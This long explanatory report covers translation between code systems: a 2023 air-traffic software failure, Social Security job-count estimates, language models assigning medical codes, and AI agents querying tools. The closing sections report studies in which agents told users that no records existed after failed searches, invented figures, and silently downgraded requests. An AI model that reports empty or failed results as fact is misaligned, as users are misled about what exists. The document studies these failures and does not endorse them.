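By the end of the day 5,592 flights had used British airspace, 26% fewer than the 7,536 forecast. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights canceled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

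### Halting, continuing or setting one plan aside

In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) defended the program's design, arguing that controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, so the software must not pass on data it cannot confirm. NATS later told the panel that the program also could not determine whether the fault was in one plan or in many. Frequentis Comsoft added that skipping a message is risky because later messages update earlier ones.

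Neither NATS nor the panel estimated the cost of continuing on the wrong reading. As a rough comparison, suppose a collision would cost £2 billion. Halting, at £75 million to £100 million, would then be cheaper only if continuing carried at least a 4% to 5% chance of a collision. One wrong route seems very unlikely to be that dangerous, since controllers also have radar and can talk to the pilot. Hundreds of wrong routes an hour might be, and the program could not rule that out.

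NATS had a third option. The program could have set the faulty plan aside for a person to enter and continued with the others. At 60 plans an hour across seven terminals, typing one plan took about seven minutes. The panel concluded that the system should have had some protection of this kind. NATS replied that the error had stopped the program before it could remove the plan from the queue.

Later tests weakened that argument by showing that setting the plan aside was technically possible. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 version of the software, which sent it for manual processing and continued processing the others. That version had a separate check for nonsensical routes, which Frequentis Comsoft left out when it rewrote the code in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed.

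An organization that designs a system to halt may not pay for most of the resulting disruption. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 delay targets, roughly 2% of the disruption's total cost. Airlines, passengers and others bore nearly all the rest. NATS argued that greater liability might discourage safety measures that cause delays. The panel disagreed and recommended stronger incentives to keep the service running.

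The error was obvious at once because the system halted, and NATS permanently fixed it within 21 days. If the system had instead produced a wrong but believable route, people might not have looked for a fault.

### From a job title to a number of jobs

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. It decides claims in up to five steps. At the fifth, the agency must show that a person who cannot do their past work could do other jobs that exist in "significant numbers" in the national economy. If such jobs exist, it denies the claim, even if none of them is vacant or nearby.

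At a hearing, the judge usually asks a vocational expert to name suitable occupations and estimate how many jobs each has. The names come from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), which the Department of Labor last revised in 1991. It describes what each job involves, such as how much lifting, but not how many people do it. Federal job counts use a newer vocabulary, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose groups are often much broader. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Ruling, SSR 24-3p* (2024) gives two extremes: the SOC group for funeral home managers matches one DOT title, and the group for inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers matches 782.

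An expert can therefore look up the total number of jobs in the group but not the number under one title. A crosswalk cannot supply this number, for the same reason that it could not restore details missing from ICD-9 codes. The "equal distribution method" estimates it by dividing the total equally among the titles.

Take a group with 10,000 jobs and 50 titles. Equal division gives each title 200 jobs, whatever the truth. Here is one way the jobs might really be distributed:

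| Titles | True number of jobs | Estimate from equal division |
|---|---|---|
| One common title | 8,000 | 200 |
| One obsolete title | 0 | 200 |
| The other 48 titles together | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| Whole group | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total is correct, so checking it does not reveal the error. A claimant who can do only the obsolete job might lose benefits because of 200 jobs that do not exist. The error can also help a claimant, since someone who can do the common job appears to have 200 jobs available instead of 8,000.

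The estimates also depend on how finely the dictionary's editors divided the work. If they had split the common title in two, there would be 51 titles with 196 jobs each, without anyone being hired or fired.

People make most of the choices in the job-title process. Federal agencies publish tables that match titles to groups, and the division can come from a program or reference publication. But the expert chooses the titles and the method, and the judge decides whether to accept the result. In the flight-plan case, software did everything from converting the file to shutting down, and people stepped in afterwards.

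### Chavez v. Berryhill

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, examined equal division in *Chavez v. Berryhill* in 2018. Kelly Chavez, who had never held a job, had a history of a brain tumor and five operations, along with migraines, back pain and numbness in her hands and feet. A vocational expert testified that she could work as a bench assembler (108,000 jobs), a domestic laundry worker (306,000) or a hand packager (57,000). The DOT code he gave for hand packager belongs to "machine-pack assembler", a job that exists only in the artillery industry.

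All three numbers came from equal division. The expert acknowledged that JobBrowser Pro, a commercial program that uses another method, estimated about 800 bench assembler jobs. His figure was 135 times as high, so at least one of the two estimates was wrong by a factor of more than 11.

The judge at the hearing asked him four times why he preferred the larger figure. He answered that 800 seemed too low and that he had not surveyed the labor market to count jobs. He also doubted that either method was very accurate. The judge accepted his numbers and denied the claim.

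The appeals court overturned that decision. It reasoned that a flaw in one method does not make another reliable, and that the agency had the burden of proof. The three estimates added up to nearly 500,000 jobs, but that didn't matter because they all had the same weakness. As an example, the court cited the 28 DOT titles for cashiers and tellers. Six exist only in the racing industry, so dividing jobs equally among the titles would put more than a fifth of the country's cashiers and tellers there.

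The ruling sent Chavez's case back to the agency and required judges to get a reasoned explanation from the expert when a claimant challenges a job estimate. It did not ban equal division or find that Chavez was disabled. Experts continued to use the method. At a hearing two weeks after the ruling, described in another Seventh Circuit opinion, an expert using equal division found 469,000 jobs for industrial cleaners. The court reversed a later denial, calling the expert's account of his estimates "inscrutable".

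### The case for rough estimates

There are good reasons to accept some inaccuracy. No federal survey counts jobs by DOT title, and an expert cannot survey the nation's employers for each claim. The legal test is whether the number of jobs is significant, so the count does not need to be exact. The court accepted these points in *Chavez*. The Social Security Administration adds that it processes millions of cases a year and has to decide them efficiently.

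An expert can also do better than dividing equally. Justia's *Hohman v. Kijakazi* (2023) describes an expert who gave some job titles more weight than others because technology had eliminated many titles and others had merged. He based the weights on 25 years of experience and 2,000 labor market surveys. The Seventh Circuit upheld the denial of benefits.

Such an estimate is good enough if a different reasonable split would not change the decision. The agency's 2024 ruling illustrates this with fast-food workers, whose DOT title shares an SOC group of 3,325,050 jobs with five others. Equal division would give each title 554,175 jobs, while the expert in the example assigns 1,300,000 to fast-food workers because that job is more common. Either figure would probably count as significant, so the judge need not determine which is more accurate, whereas a choice between 800 and 108,000 jobs could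 well decide the case.

The fast-food example also has a weakness, because the expert justifies the figure of 1,300,000 by experience, training, observation and familiarity with job market estimates, without a calculation that anyone else could repeat. Equal division is less realistic, but others can reproduce it and see what it assumes. If experts gave both figures, judges could concentrate on the cases where the difference matters.

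### What the agency changed

In a 2024 emergency message, the agency listed 13 DOT occupations that courts had questioned, according to *Two new emergency messages address reliance on some isolated and obsolete jobs* by NOSSCR, an organization of claimants' representatives. The occupations include tube operator, microfilm processor, hand almond blancher and dance-hall host. Excluding such titles prevents denials based on jobs that may no longer exist, but it does not correct the estimates for the remaining titles. In the example above, the estimate for the common title would still be 200 jobs, or 204 if the expert also removed the obsolete title from the division.

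A broader change took effect on January 6, 2025. Judges no longer have to identify and resolve conflicts between an expert's evidence and the DOT. The agency considered this requirement time-consuming and a cause of unnecessary rehearings. It now expects experts to name their sources and explain their general approach to job numbers, including how they got from a group's total to a figure for one title. If they do not, the judge should ask. But the agency prescribes no method and says a more detailed inquiry is "not usually required". It expects a claimant's representative to raise any challenge at the hearing.

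Claimants' representatives have reason to worry about that last part. In *Piemonte's Perspective*, a column on NOSSCR's site, Piemonte argues that the ruling implicitly tells judges to stop any questioning that is "more than superficial". This somewhat overstates the ruling, which still requires judges to seek more evidence when an expert omits the expected explanation. But a general explanation such as "I divided the total equally" would reveal the method without showing that the result was reliable, and a claimant without a knowledgeable representative may not know to ask for more.

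The agency revised its instructions for the fifth step again on October 28, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026), the revision clarifies how to assess people who can do only some sedentary work. The change affects which jobs count as suitable, which is a separate problem from dividing a group's total among its job titles.

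The agency had expected to replace the DOT in 2020, but in its 2024 ruling it still called the dictionary "valid and reliable". The ruling does allow experts to avoid the crosswalk by taking job requirements from the Occupational Requirements Survey, a newer federal source that uses the same SOC groups as the job counts. Experts then don't have to divide a total among old titles, but they still have to judge how many jobs within a broad group a particular claimant could do.

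## Language models as translators of codes, 2024 to 2026

A crosswalk uses only the code. In the overdose example, it would have defaulted to an accident even if the doctor had noted that a relative suspected a suicide attempt. A language model can read both the code and the doctor's note. It can also interpret shorthand such as "CP", which in a list of symptoms probably means chest pain.

Models could also save labor. Barriers to wider use of clinical data standards include the cost of mapping data from older systems and the need for specialists to do it, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026).

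### Recalling codes from memory

A language model writes a code piece by piece, like any other text, so it can produce something that looks like a code but is on no list. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official descriptions of 27,320 billing codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, giving exactly the right code for 45.9% of ICD-9-CM, 33.9% of ICD-10-CM and 49.8% of CPT descriptions.

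That test gave rare codes the same weight as common ones. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted by how often the hospitals used them, 78% of GPT-4's answers had the same or an equivalent meaning. The models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but recall was still a weakness in 2026.

Most later studies report F1, which combines two kinds of error in one score:

F1 = 2 × correct codes ÷ (2 × correct codes + wrong codes + missed codes)

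A model that gives six correct codes and four wrong ones, and misses six others, scores 12 ÷ 22, or 55%.

Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 full descriptions of the correct ICD-10 codes and asked it to write the codes from memory. Its F1 was 44%. A method that looked codes up in an index of descriptions scored 70% on the same records.

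Extra training can improve recall of codes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes two small models that almost never gave the right code before training on ICD-10-CM codes. Afterward, they were exactly right for 85% to 98% of reworded descriptions, although the one tested on full clinical notes reached only 69%. This training covers one edition of the codes, so a model would presumably need more training whenever the codes change.

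### Four ways to code a discharge summary

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on assigning a SNOMED CT code to each medical phrase in hospital discharge summaries. The study used 272 summaries, 68 of them as the test set, and tried four set-ups.

| Set-up | What the model received | What it had to produce |
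|---|---|---|
| Oracle Span | The summary and the exact position of each phrase | A code for each phrase |
| End-to-End | The summary | The phrases, their positions counted in characters, and their codes |
| Mention | The summary | The phrases, which occurrence of each it meant, and their codes |
| Retrieval | The summary, then five candidate codes for each phrase it had picked out | The phrases, then a choice from each list |

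The End-to-End scores are a poor measure of coding ability because language models are bad at counting characters. Opus had an F1 of 3% in that set-up and 61% in the Mention set-up, where software worked out the character positions.

### Codes that did not exist

Without retrieval, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes were missing from the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT, which was current when the team ran the tests. Because most of the nonexistent codes appeared only a few times each, the share rises to between 19% and 55% when each distinct code is counted once.

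The models sometimes invented codes even when a correct one existed. Born and colleagues found that, in each set-up, at least half of the 100 phrases most likely to produce a nonexistent code had a correct code in the answer key. Many were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCH and RDW.

The paper's figures for distinct codes allow a rough breakdown:

| Kind of code | Share of distinct codes, without retrieval | How software can catch it |
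|---|---|---|
| Breaks SNOMED CT's format rules | 19% to 54% | Check the format |
| Has a valid format but is not in the US edition | At most 1.3% | Look it up |
| Is in the US edition but retired | 3.6% to 4.7% | Look up its status |

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. In most set-ups, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, so nearly all of them were malformed. According to the paper's conclusion, only about a third of the erroneous codes were invented, but this does not match its detailed results.

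Some of the malformed codes were real codes from another vocabulary, LOINC, which GPT-5.2 sometimes used despite instructions to use SNOMED CT. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave 787-2, the LOINC code for that test. At other times it gave 33728-7, which is for the size of a tumor.

Models produce retired codes as well as nonexistent ones. Born and colleagues suggest that models struggle with retired codes because training text often gives a code without its edition. A retired code may be correct in an old record, but in a new one it can cause the kind of mismatch that stopped the amiodarone alert.

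The models also used codes from two to ten SNOMED CT extensions, depending on the model and set-up. Extensions are additions made by particular countries or organizations. Opus, for example, mixed codes from Britain's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. The paper does not report how many codes came from each extension, but according to the second row of the table, at most 1.3% of distinct codes were extension codes missing from the US edition. A code missing from that edition can describe the patient correctly and still fail to trigger an American hospital's rule.

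### What retrieval changed

In the Retrieval set-up, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes and the two Claude models produced one each. Retired codes fell below 1%, but F1 was only 19% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Sonnet and 23% for Opus.

One likely reason is the search, which compared each phrase with the full formal names of SNOMED CT concepts and returned the five closest. An abbreviation such as "MCH" has little in common with a formal name, so the right concept may not be among the five, and then the model cannot choose it. Born and colleagues did not try to optimize the search, so their result is stronger evidence about this search than about retrieval in general.

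It is also unclear whether retrieval made the coding less accurate. F1 was much higher in the Mention set-up, at 44% to 61%, but another score was higher with retrieval. That score measures how much of the text a model labels with the same concepts as the answer key, and for Opus it rose from 9% to 15%. In the Mention set-up, Opus supposedly found and coded 55% of the phrases, yet it coded only 45% correctly when it was told exactly where they were. F1 may therefore not measure the same thing in the two set-ups.

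A better search can greatly improve results. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions and a primary care vocabulary of about 1,300 categories. The search index held 73,563 expressions, including colloquial terms and acronyms.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.43 |
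| First search result, without a model | 0.80 |
| Best model choosing from the search results | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from the search. The vocabulary is far smaller than SNOMED CT, which makes the task easier, but an index that includes the words doctors use probably helps too.

### A competitor's test of older models

Born and most of the other researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system. They also used Emtelligent's software to re-annotate the test data, then used a small language model to remove links it classified as wrong. Emtelligent's system had an F1 of 90% on the resulting data. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair.

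The re-annotation could also have lowered the language models' scores. For example, the original annotators coded "Creat" in a list of blood results as a creatinine measurement, but the new answer key requires a *serum* creatinine measurement, so a model that gave the original code would now be marked wrong. The re-annotation does not affect the share of nonexistent codes, because checking whether a code exists does not require an answer key.

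*KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 333 clinical tasks, includes the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On its strictest measure, Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% of the tasks, compared with 16.8% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The benchmark does not test coding, so how often the newest models invent codes is still unknown. They may well do so less often than the models Born and colleagues tested, but no model can recall a code published after its training.

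### Wrong codes that exist

Software can reject a nonexistent code by checking it against a list. A wrong code that exists passes this check and can cause a failure that nobody notices. Somebody has to compare the code's meaning with the patient's record to find the error.

Such errors were more common than nonexistent codes in the Oracle Span set-up, where the models knew exactly which phrases to code:

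| Model | Correct | Nonexistent | Exists but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% | 41.9% |

A hospital that filtered out every nonexistent code would still have the errors in the last column. Some, such as the creatinine code, are near misses and might do no harm in a rule with a broad value set.

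*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version of this filter. Six models coded discharge summaries in ICD-10-CM, using tools to search the official index, read a code's full entry and consult the coding guidelines. The software rejected any code that had not appeared in an earlier search, so a model could not submit an invented one.

Even so, only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were correct, depending on the model. The model had looked up the official entry for 74% to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. Reading the entry shows that a code exists and what it means, but the model still has to judge whether it applies to the patient. The hospital's coding, which served as the answer key, also contains errors, so some of the "wrong" codes may have been right.

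The tools raised Opus 4.6's F1 from 0.18 to 0.35 on rare codes and from 0.50 to 0.58 on common ones. The models had particular trouble with injuries, which can require separate codes for the injury, its cause and the place where it happened. Between 66% and 86% of the injury-related codes they missed, depending on the type, had never appeared in any of their searches.

A check against an official table can also give false confidence. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) coded diagnoses for fictional patients. A language model suggested an ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis, and software accepted the code if it was in the official table and specific enough for billing. This check accepted 83.2% of the suggestions but did not compare each code's description with the diagnosis.

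One of the paper's examples is a patient with dangerously high blood sugar who arrived thirsty and confused. The accepted code, E11.01, is for type 2 diabetes with this complication and a coma, while E11.00 is for the same complication without a coma. The paper's summary of the case mentions confusion but no coma. Park and colleagues were more cautious with SNOMED CT, discarding every code the model suggested and matching the diagnosis names to the vocabulary instead.

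### Live access to a vocabulary service

In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to Athena, OHDSI's online vocabulary service, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside tools. The model first interprets the term, for example reading "CP" as "chest pain", and searches Athena for it. It chooses one of the results and explains its choice. Its instructions forbid it to write a concept number from memory.

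The first test used 48 drug names. With Athena, the system returned a real concept with a matching name and number every time. Without it, the model failed every time. Five of the 48 numbers it returned did not exist, and the other 43 belonged to other concepts. A filter for nonexistent codes would therefore have missed nearly 90% of the errors.

The second test used 150 terms for drugs, procedures and measurements that experts at a Texas university had already mapped for a working database. Two other experts rated both sets of mappings. The system found a concept for all 150 terms and the original experts for 142. The ratings for those 142 terms were:

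| Rating | Model with Athena | Original human mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 69.7% | 64.1% |
| Usable | 21.8% | 11.3% |
| Completely wrong | 8.5% | 24.6% |

The system took about six seconds per term. It produced no nonexistent codes, but it gave about one term in 12 a real code with the wrong meaning. Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that it eliminates hallucinations is therefore true only of nonexistent codes. Each evaluator rated only half of the terms, so the study cannot show how often they would have agreed with each other. The comparison with the human mappings already in use is still encouraging, because a quarter of those were completely wrong.

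### What 91% agreement means

Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare*, used a model to check proposed translations. They wanted to translate 1,162 ICD-10 codes from a study of drugs taken during pregnancy into two research vocabularies, MONDO for diseases and HPO for signs and symptoms. Only 1,840 of MONDO's roughly 25,600 diseases already had links to ICD-10, and HPO had only 39 links.

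The team therefore generated candidate pairs by two methods, searching for targets with similar descriptions and following existing links through SNOMED CT. GPT-4o then accepted or rejected each pair. It was supposed to accept targets with the same or a broader meaning and reject narrower ones. A physician reviewed a random sample from each method.

| Source of candidate pairs | Pairs accepted by the model | Agreement between model and physician |
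|---|---|---|
| Similar descriptions | 42.3% | 78% |
| Links through SNOMED CT | 14.7% | 91% |

Most pairs in the group with 91% agreement were bad, which made high agreement easier to reach. If the sample was typical, a physician who rejected every pair without reading it would have agreed with the model about 85% of the time. Rejecting every pair in the other group would have given about 58% agreement, so the 78% there is arguably as good a result. The agreement figures also cover only the proposed pairs, and the route through SNOMED CT produced none for 31% of the ICD-10 codes.

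The model's mistakes often involved the level of detail. In a related test on uncoded text, it wrongly approved 98 of 1,401 pairs, and 57 of those had a target that was too narrow. It also matched a floppy larynx present from birth with one acquired later. A human coder can make such mistakes too, but a program that automatically accepts such an answer from the model adds a fact to the record that nobody observed.

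### Tables compared with models

Unlike a table, a language model may not translate the same code the same way every time. In *Towards automated phenotype definition extraction using large language models*, GPT-4 wrote lists of codes for selecting patients, much like value sets. Its codes overlapped with those in human definitions by 51% on average, ranging from 20% to 89%. The overlap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged 41%. Both models are old, but a hospital that switches to a newer one could still see its translations change even though the vocabulary has not.

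Consistency also makes errors easier to find. Removing the bad entries from the UK Biobank crosswalk, for example, eliminated nearly all the false metabolic diagnoses. A model that translates each record separately can make a different mistake each time, so there may be no single entry to correct.

People are not perfectly consistent either, and a model's help does not necessarily make them more so. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in Seoul coded 2,261 short pieces of hospital text, first alone and about four months later with suggestions from a model-based system. Their first code was correct for 83.7% of the texts without suggestions and 86.8% with them, compared with 70.1% for the system alone. Coding time fell by 54%, but the specialists agreed with each other less often with the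 suggestions. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since they coded the same texts both times. The time saving is approximate because they reported their own times in the first round and software recorded them in the second.

Tables are also easier to audit, because anyone can read an entry, compare it with last year's and see which records it affects. For example, the table in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) has no exact target for a particular multiple sclerosis score. It uses the general concept "severity score" with the qualifier "multiple sclerosis" instead, and a reader can see and question that choice.

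A system based on a language model can keep a comparable record if its designers plan for it. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes software that has a model write short descriptions of medical procedures, then searches the official catalog for matching codes. The software stores the candidate codes and their similarity scores. An auditor can see whether an error arose in the description, the search or the final choice, but cannot predict from the log how the model will handle the next record.

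Language models have the advantage of being able to use context. Cohen and colleagues also tested coding on transcripts of real doctor's visits, where people rarely use the official wording. The look-up method that had done so well on exact descriptions had an F1 of only 21%, while Opus 4.6 scored 31% by reading the whole transcript and writing the codes itself.

A model can also ask about missing details, as the makers of the SNOMED CT crosswalk intended software to do. When Opus could ask up to five short questions, its F1 rose to 44%. A simulated doctor who knew the correct codes answered the questions, so a real doctor's answers might help less. About 9% of the questions made the result worse, sometimes because the answer added a detail, such as the side of the body, that the record did not support.

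Hospitals can use different methods for different codes. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (2026) describes a tool that suggests codes using a language model and a store of reference mappings. The store raised accuracy by more than six percentage points. In hospital networks that probably shared a record system, simple look-ups handled most cases, and more than 94% of diagnoses matched exactly.

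A model can help build a translation table, and people can check each entry before it affects thousands of records. But for a code such as the one for an overdose of unstated intent, no single entry can be right for every patient, so a person or a model still has to read the patient's note.

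## AI agents that query systems through codes, 2025 to 2026

A language model that codes a discharge summary can read the doctor's text before choosing a code. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on the results, often has to choose a code before it has seen any records, because it needs the code to search for them. If the system it searches uses a different code, the search may return nothing, and the agent may tell its user that no records exist.

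### How an agent fills in a search

Developers give the agent's model a description of each tool it can call. The description names the tool's parameters, which are like the fields on a search form, and usually explains each one in a sentence. When a user asks for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, the model chooses a people-search tool and writes a value for each parameter. Software sends the values to the service and passes the response back to the model, which makes another call or answers the user.

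Some descriptions include an enumeration, a list of a parameter's permitted values, so a program called a validator can reject any other value before the request reaches the service. But many descriptions specify only that the value must be text. The permitted values may appear in a sentence of documentation, which a validator cannot enforce, or nowhere.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made four calls to a commercial people-search service, varying only the job level and the company size.

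| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The service uses "vp" for vice presidents and takes size ranges written with a comma. The second search found nobody because "vice_president" is not one of the service's values. In the third search, the service ignored the range written with a hyphen, since the count is the same as with no range.

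All four responses had the standard success code and no error message. An agent that receives the zero cannot tell whether no such people exist or the service did not recognize the value. The error in the third response is even harder to detect. About 82% of the 160,884 people it counted work at companies outside the requested range, but the total is believable.

Remembering "vp" would not help the agent at another service in the study, where "vp" returns nothing and vice presidents come under "executive". Each service has its own controlled vocabulary, and the agent has to translate into it, usually without a crosswalk.

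### What 721,320 parameters declare

Li and colleagues used a program to measure how often services publish their rules in a form that software can check. It examined 2,501 public interface descriptions containing 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2% had any checkable rule, such as an enumeration, a format or a numeric limit. At least one rule appeared only in words in 40.1% of the descriptions.

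Some of the remaining 85% of parameters, such as those for a person's name or a search phrase, need no list of permitted values. The program found a list given only in words for 0.3% of the parameters, or about 2,200, and a format given only in words for 1.6%. The true share with hidden lists is probably higher, because the program could not detect lists that the documentation never mentions.

The share with a list given only in words was 2.4% on Monid, a commercial platform that lets agents call many companies' services through one account. Li and colleagues suggest that software generates many public descriptions from program code, where the list already exists, while people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, the problem may be more common in the tools that agents use.

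### Altered calls to 27 vendors

The team then tested live services through Monid. For each parameter, they made a call without it, a call with a valid value, and calls with altered values that a model might write, such as a synonym, a plural or a hyphen in place of an underscore. They compared the number of results and the first five rows.

| Result of the altered call | How the study classified it |
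|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | Correctly understood |
| Empty, although the valid value found something | Silent failure |
| Same as without the parameter | Silent failure |
| Anything else | Silent failure |

The services of 27 vendors correctly interpreted 47 of the 219 altered calls that were scored. Of the other 172 calls, 111 broke a rule that software could check, and none of these failed silently. The remaining 61 broke a rule that was stated only in words, and 44 of them (72%) failed silently.

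The 0 of 111 figure mostly reflects Monid's own validator, which produced 110 of the 111 errors and never passed those requests to the vendors. The result shows that a validator enforces the rules it can read, but not that vendors who publish enumerations handle wrong values better. An agent that calls a vendor directly might get no error. The 44 silent failures did happen at the vendors, because those requests had passed the validator.

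The validator's error messages were also more useful. They named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values, which an agent can use to correct its request. All 14 vendor rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves an agent to guess at the correction.

The 219 calls tested only 71 parameters, and altered values for the same parameter are likely to fail together, so the paper's very small p-value overstates the evidence. The vendor breakdown in its appendix adds up to 64 silent failures, not 44, possibly because it includes unstable services that the team later excluded. The sample covers only read-only services on Monid that cost at most two cents a call, so 72% is not an estimate for services in general.

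All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors rather than well on the platform. But the finding that a validator in front of the vendors caught every checkable error favors Monid, which provides one. Monid's checks were also uneven. When the team sent five services a parameter that no description mentioned, one request produced an error and four went through without one. The team has published every call with an identification number, so outsiders can check individual results.

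### One example value and 88 failures

Li and colleagues next gave twelve models tasks that used three of one vendor's parameters, none of which had an enumeration. The tasks were in ordinary English and avoided the vendor's own terms. The documentation listed all the main values for two of the parameters. For the third, a person's department, it gave one example, "executive", although the service accepted about 18 values.

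| What the documentation gave | Silent failures as published | Silent failures with an enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| One example value | 88 of 88 | 0 of 89 |
| The values, in words | 9 of 178 | 1 of 176 |

The models guessed reasonable values, such as "human_resources" and "customer_service", but the service required "hr" and "support". When the documentation gave the values, the models usually translated well. For example, when asked for people with a "verified" email address, they wrote the vendor's term, "valid", all 23 times.

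All 88 failures involve one parameter at one vendor. They show how badly a hidden list can mislead every model tested, but they don't measure how often agents fail. None of the 355 calls to two other vendors returned an empty result. One of these vendors required language codes that its documentation didn't mention, but every model still wrote "en", "es" and "fr" because these are widely known standards.

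The number of visible parameters also mattered. When the team showed the models all 20 of a service's parameters, every call from two models included a value they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five other models never did this. The team therefore showed only the three relevant parameters in the main test, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

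The other additional vendor sold cars and described the condition parameter as "used or new". The parameter also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned, meaning used cars that have passed an inspection program. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote "used" in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars, but the search had dropped the certification the user asked for.

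Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. It resembles the loss of detail in a crosswalk, but here no table records the translation. The altered-call test cannot detect it because the request is valid and returns sensible results, so somebody has to compare the request with what the user wanted. With "cpo" in an enumeration, downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

### What the agents told their users

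In 192 further runs, the models saw the service's real responses and could make more calls before answering. Of these runs, 94 ended with an empty result, in every case because of the vocabulary mismatch.

| Behavior after an empty result | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Tried again with a different value | 12% |
| Recovered any correct results | 0% |
| Told the user that no such people exist | 41% |
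| Did so without any caveat | 28% |
| Invented a figure | 12% |

When models were asked how many people work in engineering roles at American companies, one gave a figure of zero and another gave five to seven million, which did not come from the service. Most answers included a caveat.

The study counts a failure as detected only if the model tried again. One answer suggested that the department filter might need a different value, but the model did not search again, so that failure counted as undetected. The 12% therefore understates how often models flagged a possible problem, although a warning alone leaves the user to investigate with less information than the agent had.

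The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. To find information security staff, they tried "information security", then "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service lists these people under "it". One model looking for engineers dropped the filter and got results covering 42,619,384 people from every department.

Li and colleagues recommend repeating an empty search without the filter to find out why it returned nothing. This does not distinguish an invalid filter value from a valid one that nobody matched, because the unfiltered search would return results in both cases. Sending an obviously meaningless value is more informative. If the service rejects it, an empty result for "vice_president" probably means that nobody matched. If the service returns an empty list for the meaningless value too, the agent still cannot tell whether "vice_president" was valid.

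Services could remove the doubt by stating what they did with a request. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that never returned more than 20 documents, so its output began "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. In 1,200 runs with models from three families, adding such missing information to the output cut the rate of unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a better model cannot supply a fact that the interface omits.

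Scientific databases have similar faults. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 tests of 15 biological databases. At least 77 of them arose in the databases' interfaces or in the software connecting them to the agent, before the model had anything to interpret. The team chose tests that targeted suspected faults, so 91 of 198 is not an estimate of how often such queries fail in general.

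### Factory stations with invented names

Sometimes the agent needs an identifier that exists only inside one organization. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that looked up quality problems at a bonding station in a simulated aircraft factory. The station's identifier was S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1" and found no records. It reported excellent quality, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

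Chethan, who works at Siemens, then ran 72 questions through one model, Qwen3-32B. The questions covered 12 tools in each of six simulated operations (five factories and a warehouse). When the tools accepted any text, the model invented 31 identifiers (43%). When each tool listed the permitted identifiers and the software rejected all others, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

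The design nearly guaranteed the 0%, because the software would have blocked an invented identifier. The 72 correct results are more informative, since the model could still have chosen the wrong station from the list. But most of the operations had only six stations, and Chethan wrote both the simulations and the questions. The 43% comes from one model and might be much lower with a stronger one.

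The paper also reports the empty results inconsistently. In the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results, but the table shows 27 empty results in addition to the 31 invented identifiers. In both, only 14 of the 72 searches without a list gave the correct result.

The experiment added the list of permitted identifiers together with other information, such as each station's failure codes and the regulations that apply to it. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the other information. Chethan expects that the list alone would have prevented most of the invented identifiers.

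### Correct answers from failed searches

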